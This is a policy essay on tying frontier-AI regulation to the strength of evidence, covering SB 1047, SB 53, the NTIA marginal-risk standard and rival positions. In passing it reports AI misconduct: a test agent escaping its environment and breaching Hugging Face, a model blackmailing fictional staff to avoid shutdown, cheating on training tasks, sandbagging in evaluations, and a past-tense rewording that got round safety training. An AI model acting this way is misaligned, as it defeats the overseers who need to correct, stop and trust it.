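# Regulating AI in proportion to the evidence of risk

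## What it means to tie AI rules to evidence

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about biology. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at any given time. A few companies build them, and governments have argued for several years about how tightly to regulate them. Most sides accept in principle that the burden of a rule should match the danger it addresses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls regulation well designed when a company's duties are proportionate to the risk and not so heavy that they curb innovation.

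Tying AI rules to evidence would mean making the law stricter as signs of danger accumulate and looser where they fail to appear. No instrument measures the danger of a frontier model, so regulators have to rely on evidence, some of it good but much of it thin, that changes with every generation of models. People disagree about whether tying rules to evidence is wise and whether a legislature could write such a law.

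One of the two dangers that dominate the debate is misuse, the risk that people use an AI system to cause serious harm, above all with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For example, someone with a grudge and a first-year knowledge of biology might ask a model how to grow and spread a pathogen, and get laboratory guidance that would otherwise take years of training to acquire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

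Autonomy risk is the risk that a system causes serious harm by acting in ways its developer and user did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began with an unreleased OpenAI model in an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking.

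### Severity, strength and specificity

Arguments about the dangers of AI tend to conflate severity, strength of evidence and specificity. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Strength of evidence is how good the grounds are for thinking it could happen. Specificity is how precisely anyone can say what would go wrong and which measure would prevent it. A risk can rank high on one of these and low on another.

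Suppose engineers conclude from excellent data that one of a city's 300 bridges will collapse within ten years, but they can't tell which one. The harm is severe and the evidence is strong, but the mayor doesn't know which bridge to repair. She can close every bridge, inspect them all, or wait. If the engineers could identify the bridge and its corroded bearing, she could order that one repair.

Legislators considering frontier AI have often had to work with evidence of uncertain strength. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could already see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons that threatened millions, or misbehave on its own in ways that in extreme cases threatened humanity. It could not see what form the risks would take, how best to test for them or how to reduce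 them. He argues that a statute from those years could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the main sources of danger. Amodei runs a company that such a statute would bind, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check the reasoning by trying to draft the rule. "No developer shall release a model that could escape human control" gives an inspector nothing to inspect, so a careful company and a careless one could both swear that they comply. An inspector could enforce "Developers shall store model weights on systems that meet a given security standard" (weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model), but this rule helps only if the harm would involve stolen weights.

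### What can count as evidence

Incidents are the hardest evidence for sceptics to dismiss, because the harm has happened, but they are also the last evidence to arrive. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026), the law firm Baker Botts observed that the incidents leading AI developers had recently disclosed included no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. One would expect that record if the danger were small, but also if it were large and the models capable of causing it had only just appeared. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of rare and very large harms. Records also have gaps. Bommasani and colleagues point to vaccine reactions, where some evidence suggests that few of the people required to report adverse events do so.

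The same study argues that policy need not wait for harm, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The comparison is sound but limited, because physicists could calculate a bomb's yield from a theory that experiments had already confirmed in detail, and AI has no comparable theory. The study itself calls the field's scientific foundations immature.

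Evaluations, in which a tester sets a model a task and scores the result, come earlier. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, which the California study lists among signs of growing biological risk, though knowing virology is not the same as being able to make a virus. Success in such a test proves that a model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt or better tools might have drawn the ability out.

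Controlled trials with people address that last gap. Researchers give one group an AI system and another group ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well they do on the same task. The difference, called uplift, is how much the AI raises a person's chance of completing the task. Uplift is close to what Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on, which is the risk that AI adds to those society already lives with. Trials are slow, so the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers must also use harmless stand-in tasks, because no ethics board would let volunteers build a weapon, and someone must then argue that success at the stand-in carries over to the real task.

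Forecasts and scenarios can help a government estimate how long it may have to prepare, but they do not show that a harm will occur. Forecasts about AI also vary widely. In 2025, some experts thought AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could arise within months. Theoretical arguments can identify dangers furthest ahead, before anyone has observed them. One well-known argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Such arguments seldom give a probability and rarely point to a specific test or remedy.

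Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For others, particularly those that depend on abilities models may gain in future, the case rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The gravest risks fall mostly in the second group, so a standard of proof that sounds neutral can decide whether they are regulated.

### Why danger is hard to know in advance

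Engineers train a frontier model on data rather than programming each of its abilities, and then find out what it can do. They cannot always predict which behaviours a new model will show. A model that passed a test in spring may also be able to do more by autumn, because many recent gains have come from refinement after the initial training or from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

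Tests also miss some risks. Researchers have got past a model's safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. In experiments, some models have performed worse when evaluated than elsewhere, which is known as sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

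A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one study they describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Risk is even harder for outsiders to judge, because the company that built a model holds most of the information about its training and internal test results.

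### Two dilemmas

These difficulties create what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, and evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed in the meantime. The report recommends no policy, and its statement of the dilemma favours neither acting early nor waiting. Which error is worse depends on how severe the harm could be, how costly the rule is, and how soon better evidence will come.

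David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that the effects of a technology are hard to predict until people use it widely, and that by then it is entrenched and hard to change. Waiting for evidence therefore makes a technology harder to control, even when the evidence arrives before the harm does. Open-weight frontier AI models are a clear example, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, nobody can recall the copies.

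Collingridge himself advised keeping technologies and decisions flexible, so that mistakes would do little damage and society could learn from them quickly. This works well for errors a society can absorb, but it helps less with a harm that comes all at once and leaves no chance to try again.

### The ladder of rules

Regulation is not a single switch, and most proposals for frontier AI sit somewhere on a ladder with five rungs.

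The lowest level of regulation is disclosure, which requires developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do. The next level is outside testing, in which a body other than the developer examines the models or audits the company. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028 (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). The third level is required safeguards, in which the law sets protections that a developer must have in place, such as security standards for model weights or a working way to shut a system down.

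A measure stronger than these is the power to block a release or halt a model already in use. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The strongest measure is a ban on a whole class of systems. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the ideas now before American lawmakers.

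Regulatory measures differ in the kind of evidence they need as well as in how much they burden a company. Disclosure makes sense even when nobody knows exactly what to look for. Requiring a safeguard takes evidence specific enough to show which safeguard would help, and blocking a model takes strong evidence about that model. Prohibition needs little evidence about how the harm would occur, because it closes every route at once. For the same reason, its supporters need strong evidence of severe harm to justify such a broad restriction.

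### Which models, and which harms

A law also has to define whom it covers. It usually does so with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the rule. In the United States the common threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations. SB 53 uses it, and so does the FRONTIER Act in the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Both count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of the US figure.

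Computation is attractive to lawmakers because developers can estimate it before training begins, fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, and outsiders who run the data centres may be able to verify it. But it is a poor measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues list the reasons: better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation, models for different kinds of data use very different amounts, and the figure doesn't reflect how widely people use a model or for what. They conclude that a compute threshold may work best as an easy first filter, to pick out developers who might deserve a closer look. A capability threshold, which triggers stricter safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability at a certain level, tracks the danger far better, but nobody can apply one until the model has been built and tested.

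For the harm itself, American legislators have settled on a fairly uniform definition. As the statute reads in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

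- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so the law includes a rough test of uplift. The requirement of a single incident excludes more, since a million small frauds would not count, however large the total loss.

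The FRONTIER Act's definition is nearly the same, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Under Anthropic's draft of a rival federal bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on that scale, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would therefore use the same severity threshold that determines what companies must disclose in California to limit when the government can block a model. All these texts define severity with numbers, but they describe the strength of evidence with adjectives such as "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent", and none of the definitions attaches a probability to them.

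People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do, broadly in four ways. Some would regulate only harms that have already been observed, because they think rules against conjectured harms cost a great deal and often target the wrong problems. Others want disclosure now, so that evidence builds up, and later what they call surgical rules, each limited to a specific risk supported by evidence and imposing the least burden that addresses it. A third group would decide the response in advance through if-then commitments, which require a particular safeguard once a model shows a particular dangerous ability. A fourth group, in the spirit of the precautionary principle, wants governments to act before the evidence is complete, arguing that complete evidence of the worst harms may come only when they happen.

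## The case for regulating only harms that have been shown

People who would regulate only demonstrated harms object to governments restricting AI before they know whether it is dangerous, though they do not usually deny that it could be. A rule that restricts what a company may build or publish takes freedom away from people who may be right to doubt the danger, and on this view the state owes them a justification they could accept. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

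A more practical argument is that early rules tend to aim at the wrong things. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, defined the models of concern partly as those with at least tens of billions of weights. By July 2024, Meta had an 8-billion-weight model that outperformed its older 70-billion-weight model on a number of benchmarks.

Supporters also point out that existing law already covers much of the harm. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime with or without an AI model, and banks and drug makers answer to regulators whatever software they use. But courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it can be hard to prove what caused it. A company cannot pay damages larger than its assets, so this argument is weakest for the rare and very large harms that frontier AI bills address.

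The last argument is that rules seldom go away. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that emergency powers over AI could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish. They point out that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. The example also partly weakens the argument, because court rulings and executive action eventually rolled those restrictions back.

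### The fight over SB 1047

The 2024 debate over a California bill, SB 1047, brought these arguments together. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, described its requirements in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take reasonable steps to reduce any such danger, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. The bill would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models. It required no licence and no government approval before release. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

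In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups asked California's governor to veto the AI safety bill. They called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet misused a model it covered to cause mass casualties.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had made a more careful case to Wiener in a letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She supported guarding against "demonstrable risks", including misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes, but saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She also objected that the science of testing was too young for the bill to work, because the bill relied on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet written and developers had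 no standardised test for determining with confidence that a model was capable of critical harm. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. A week later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to urge a veto, Government Technology reported.

Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons capabilities as a potential threat, and that an expert who had tested one model intensively thought such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. NIST had just issued detailed draft guidance. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear. He also corrected Lofgren on the shutdown duty, which ended once a developer released the weights.

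Lofgren was right that Wiener had little measured evidence. He relied mainly on expert judgement and developers' warnings. But one of her objections weakens the other. If nobody could yet test reliably for a dangerous ability, the lack of evidence for it was not very reassuring.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In the same message he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, although people often quote the line about evidence as a rejection of precaution. Most of his criticism was that the bill selected models by cost and computation, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing trivial work and miss a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous. A broader law could answer that complaint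 as easily as no law could.

Wiener called any suggestion that his bill lacked empirical support "patently absurd" in a statement published by the California State Senate. Newsom enlisted outside experts to study the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and their work became the California report of 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, without a catastrophe to prompt a compromise, he signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill, which requires disclosure but not the third-party audits originally in SB 1047.

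### Marginal risk

Lofgren's letter cited a report that made the demand for evidence more precise. Biden's executive order had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, what to do about open-weight models. In response, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) set out a standard called marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that gives instructions for making a toxin adds little risk if a search engine returns the same instructions.

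For open weights, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- it is greater than the risk from comparable models whose weights are not public;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less capable AI models;
- it goes beyond the risk from open models already released, which nobody can recall.

By this standard, the evidence in July 2024 was thin. NTIA reported that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

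NTIA therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to prepare to do so later if necessary. The government would first collect evidence through research, disclosure and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. It would then compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities months or years later. This delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", matters because a restriction works best before a dangerous ability appears in weights that anyone can download.

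This programme is more demanding than waiting, and NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to carry out much of it. It also admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after the models had been developed or released.

The third condition also deals poorly with gradual increases in risk. If each year's open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, none may add enough risk to justify a restriction, yet the total increase over several years could be large. NTIA did warn that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another, but a regulator who applied the test one model at a time could still miss the cumulative increase.

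### Resilience under uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, so they reject multiplying that probability by the size of the harm, as many people would do with an uncertain danger. An insurer can price a car policy from records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules and the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

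"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a speculative risk. This means that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. A 10% estimate of nuclear war within a decade is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether the war will happen.

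Given this uncertainty, they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Their main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. They would put the defence against fraudulent emails in email filters, browsers and staff training, because a marketer and a fraudster can give a model the same request for a persuasive email. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI. They oppose measures such as licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights, because they think determined adversaries would get around these restrictions, while defenders would lose useful tools and depend on a few suppliers.

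When Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, it could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made the American developers limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, so a restriction meant to hinder attackers also hindered Hugging Face's defense.

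In another respect, the breach fits their account badly. They expected organisations to give AI systems consequential powers only after the systems had proved reliable in less important work. But the model that began the breach did its damage during a test. OpenAI had not released it, so no customer had been able to decide whether to trust it.

Building resilience also costs money and takes years. Somebody has to secure hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 essay that the federal record on this is underwhelming. The availability of better defences is a much weaker argument against restricting models if nobody builds them.

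The legal scholar who reviewed the 2025 essay for Jotwell noted that its argument does not apply to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour some new duties on developers, including transparency, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection. They call such rules "evidence-seeking policies".

### From Frazier to the White House

In January 2026, Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, proposed to limit intervention to "proven, empirical risks at the frontier" and leave ordinary applications, which he calls "Boring AI", free to develop without permission (Frazier, 2026, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). He gives the example of proposals in Utah and Washington to make AI companion services remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether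 the reminders work, and they may teach people to ignore warnings that matter. He wants such laws to fund data gathering on their effects and to expire unless legislators renew them.

Some members of Congress preferred a simpler way to stop premature state laws, a moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again late in the year through the annual defence bill. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* judged that attempt unlikely to succeed. It argued that Congress should instead override narrow categories of state law over several years, in response to what states do. The second attempt also failed, but in December President Trump signed an executive order discouraging state regulation.

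A moratorium on state AI laws fits poorly with the principle that rules should follow evidence. A state that found strong evidence of a new danger in the second year of a ten-year ban would have had to wait another eight years to regulate it, unless Congress acted or an older, general law applied. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a shorter period in a draft federal bill in June 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft would override state laws on how developers build models but leave state rules on the use of AI in place. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

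Trump went further on 14 September. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk had backed him. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) and other news reports, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. He argued that restrictions would help China. He also made a version of the existing-law argument. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports him saying that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

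Trump named no finding that would change his mind, so his position is not really a standard of evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with the worry about coercion. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of more justification, when it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens those not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A president who decides case by case which models are too dangerous can easily do all three.

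### When there is no record to consult

The most serious objection to this position is that a new technology has no long safety record to rely on. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, points out that geologists were reasonably confident Mount St. Helens would erupt before it did in 1980, though it had been quiet for more than a century. It adds that the FBI had intelligence before September 2001 about terrorists training for attacks with aircraft, although nobody had ever deliberately flown a plane into a skyscraper.

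These cases show that a first disaster can be foreseeable, though they don't show that an AI disaster is. The geologists could observe earthquakes and a growing bulge on the mountain, and they understood how volcanoes work. People are also more likely to remember warnings that came true than those that didn't. Still, the examples refute the claim that a harm must happen before there can be good evidence of it.

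The reply has a second part, which I think is harder to answer: some evidence exists only if someone has to gather it.

According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, described it publicly on 16 July. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, legislators might have had no incident to discuss. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two other incidents, from May and June, that came to light only later, and treats them as signs that incidents risk being underreported.

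If a government waits for evidence but lets companies decide what to look for and what to report, it will tend to underestimate the danger. The Center for AI Policy concludes that even if today's safety tests were worthless, the law should still require developers to analyse and report, so that later rules have a basis. NTIA accepts much of this argument in calling for compulsory audits, as do Narayanan and Kapoor in calling for reporting duties. A sceptic can consistently accept such duties because they cost little and are easy to justify to people who doubt the danger, but they still bind companies before anyone has shown a catastrophic harm.

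### What would be enough

Supporters of this position have described the evidence they find lacking in more detail than the evidence they would accept. Lofgren asked in 2024 for a "sound evidentiary basis", and her complaint about immature tests implies that she would give considerable weight to a reliable, standardised test showing a dangerous ability. Newsom wanted an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. NTIA offered the clearest procedure, but it left the government to set most of the thresholds.

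Frazier is the clearest example of someone with this view who decided that the events of 2026 had met his standard. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that an attacker with little skill could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks. In *The End of the AI Binary* (May 2026), Frazier cited these results and the weak defences of hospitals, banks and the US Navy, and wrote that Congress "must pass a new law to establish a mandatory vetting process". He thought the president had no legal basis to create such a process alone, and he wanted the law to include regular reviews and an expiry date.

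For Frazier, a risk can evidently count as "proven" without a catastrophic attack if independent testers have demonstrated the relevant ability and there is evidence that the likely targets cannot defend themselves. This is a much lower standard than that of the 2024 industry letter, which cited the absence of real mass-casualty attacks. His argument is mainly confined to cyberattacks, and he offered no comparable evidence on biological weapons or loss of control.

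Kapoor and Narayanan, writing the same month, drew a different conclusion from AI's growing cyber abilities. They accepted that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk, and that testing before release could give defenders useful time. But open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so Kapoor and Narayanan thought that restrictions could give defenders at most a few months and that investing in defence was more urgent. Both essays appeared before the Hugging Face breach.

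That breach did influence some legislators. A bipartisan group of senators cited it in a letter of 3 August, quoted in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, as proof that the federal government "cannot be passive". The safety rules in Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, however, predate the breach. He introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the attack, but he and Trahan had released the draft containing those rules on 4 June, more than a month before the agent escaped.

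## The case for disclosure first and narrow rules later

If some evidence of AI's risks will be gathered only when someone is required to gather it, a government has a reason to regulate a little before it knows how dangerous AI is. People who take this position agree with the sceptics that early rules tend to address the wrong problems. They would start with a transparency law, which requires developers to disclose information but doesn't set a safety standard. If the disclosures point to a specific danger, legislators would then write a narrow rule to address it.

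The fullest statement of this position is Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to bear large costs voluntarily. But a law imposes costs on everyone, including people who doubt the risk, and some of them may turn out to be right. He sees "a decent chance" that governments will eventually need to do much more, but only if there is stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and it is specific enough for someone to write a rule that would help.

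### Why disclosure comes first

Amodei's best support for the claim that early rules miss the real risks is Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, and the list is likely to miss some of the biggest risks. The 95% is an illustration rather than a measurement, and Anthropic judges for itself which requirements mattered. Still, Anthropic knew its models better than any legislator could, and it could change the policy whenever it liked. A legislature would probably make the same mistakes and take longer to correct them.

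Disclosure avoids much of this problem because asking a company what it has found doesn't require predicting the danger correctly. It also takes fairly little extra work for a company that already runs the tests. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, often with hundreds of pages on its abilities and risks, and a transparency law makes competitors do something similar. Amodei adds in a footnote that the search must be honest enough to turn up evidence that danger is lacking, too. This matters because a process that could only tighten the rules would not tie them to evidence. He does not say how many years of reassuring reports would justify loosening the rules.

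The narrow rules come last. A "surgical" rule has a specific target and limited collateral damage, but it can still be strong. Amodei writes that if truly strong evidence of a risk emerges, the rules should be proportionately strong.

### Autonomy and biology

In January, Amodei proposed starting with transparency on autonomy risk and went no further, although he had seen worrying behaviour in experiments. In one, researchers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another, Claude cheated on training tasks after researchers had told it not to, then began to behave destructively in other ways. He concludes that something could go badly wrong, but rejects the claim that it will inevitably, or even by default.

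The cheating experiment also shows why a detailed rule would have been premature. Anthropic's researchers solved the problem by telling the model to cheat and explaining that this would help them understand the training tasks. A legislator writing a rule in advance would more likely have required developers to forbid cheating, which was the instruction that had caused the problem.

Amodei thought that a targeted law on biological weapons might be due soon. Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. He believed models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process of making a weapon.

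There was also a known remedy in classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers about biological weapons. Anthropic runs them, and they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. Some other companies use them too, but they don't have to, and Amodei worries that competition will tempt companies to drop them to save money. A law requiring such classifiers would be about as narrowly targeted as a rule on frontier AI can be, because legislators would know the harm, the safeguard, its approximate price and why companies might not keep using it voluntarily. Amodei still wanted transparency requirements first.

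The same principle led him to different conclusions about the two dangers, mostly because the evidence on biology was more specific. He did not think autonomy risk was less severe.

### How a law can produce evidence

The California report of June 2025 uses historical cases, including tobacco, to explain why a government cannot simply wait for researchers to publish. Cigarette companies knew a good deal about the dangers of smoking from their own research but kept it from the public, so policymakers lacked evidence that already existed. The report recommends public disclosure by developers, protection for employees who raise concerns, a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who test models in good faith, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. The safe harbour matters because a company's terms of service may allow it to ban a researcher who exposes a flaw.

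Bommasani, Arora and colleagues generalized the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025. They write that evidence should shape policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure about safety practices, monitor harms afterwards and protect independent research. Arvind Narayanan co-wrote the paper although he doubts that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which shows that people who disagree about the danger can agree on measures for finding out about it.

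These instruments also make up for one another's weaknesses. A published test result shows only what the company decided to test. An outside researcher may look for something else, and an incident report can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have turned parts of this programme into law. California's SB 53 came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the burden falls on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a basic transparency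 report and report serious incidents, so Amodei is not quite right that the law does not apply at all to companies below that threshold.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what level of risk it considers serious, and what it does about those risks. It must review the framework every year. Before it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results.

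Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This requirement fills a gap in ordinary product regulation, which usually begins when a company sells something. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, began with a model that OpenAI had not released.

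The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough to face the full set of duties, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports the same 72-hour limit, shortened to 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits by independent bodies with expertise in frontier-model safety, and large developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

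The laws reach well beyond these states, because they apply to any frontier developer whose models people there can use. In Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, lawyers describe the result as effectively a national framework. They count only a handful of models above the threshold today, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The industry has mostly accepted the laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it unanimously, released a voluntary governance framework matched to the three laws.

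### What the filings have shown so far

California's law has been in force for eleven months, and the public has learned little from what companies send to the state. The quarterly risk summaries are confidential. In February 2026 the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The statute requires the office to publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year, starting in January 2027.

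Companies' public documents have been more informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads them closely, finds that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain things that embarrass the company or alarm the reader (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, December 2026). It is hard to know how much of this is due to the law, since Anthropic published long system cards before any state required them. The law may make more difference to companies that would rather publish nothing.

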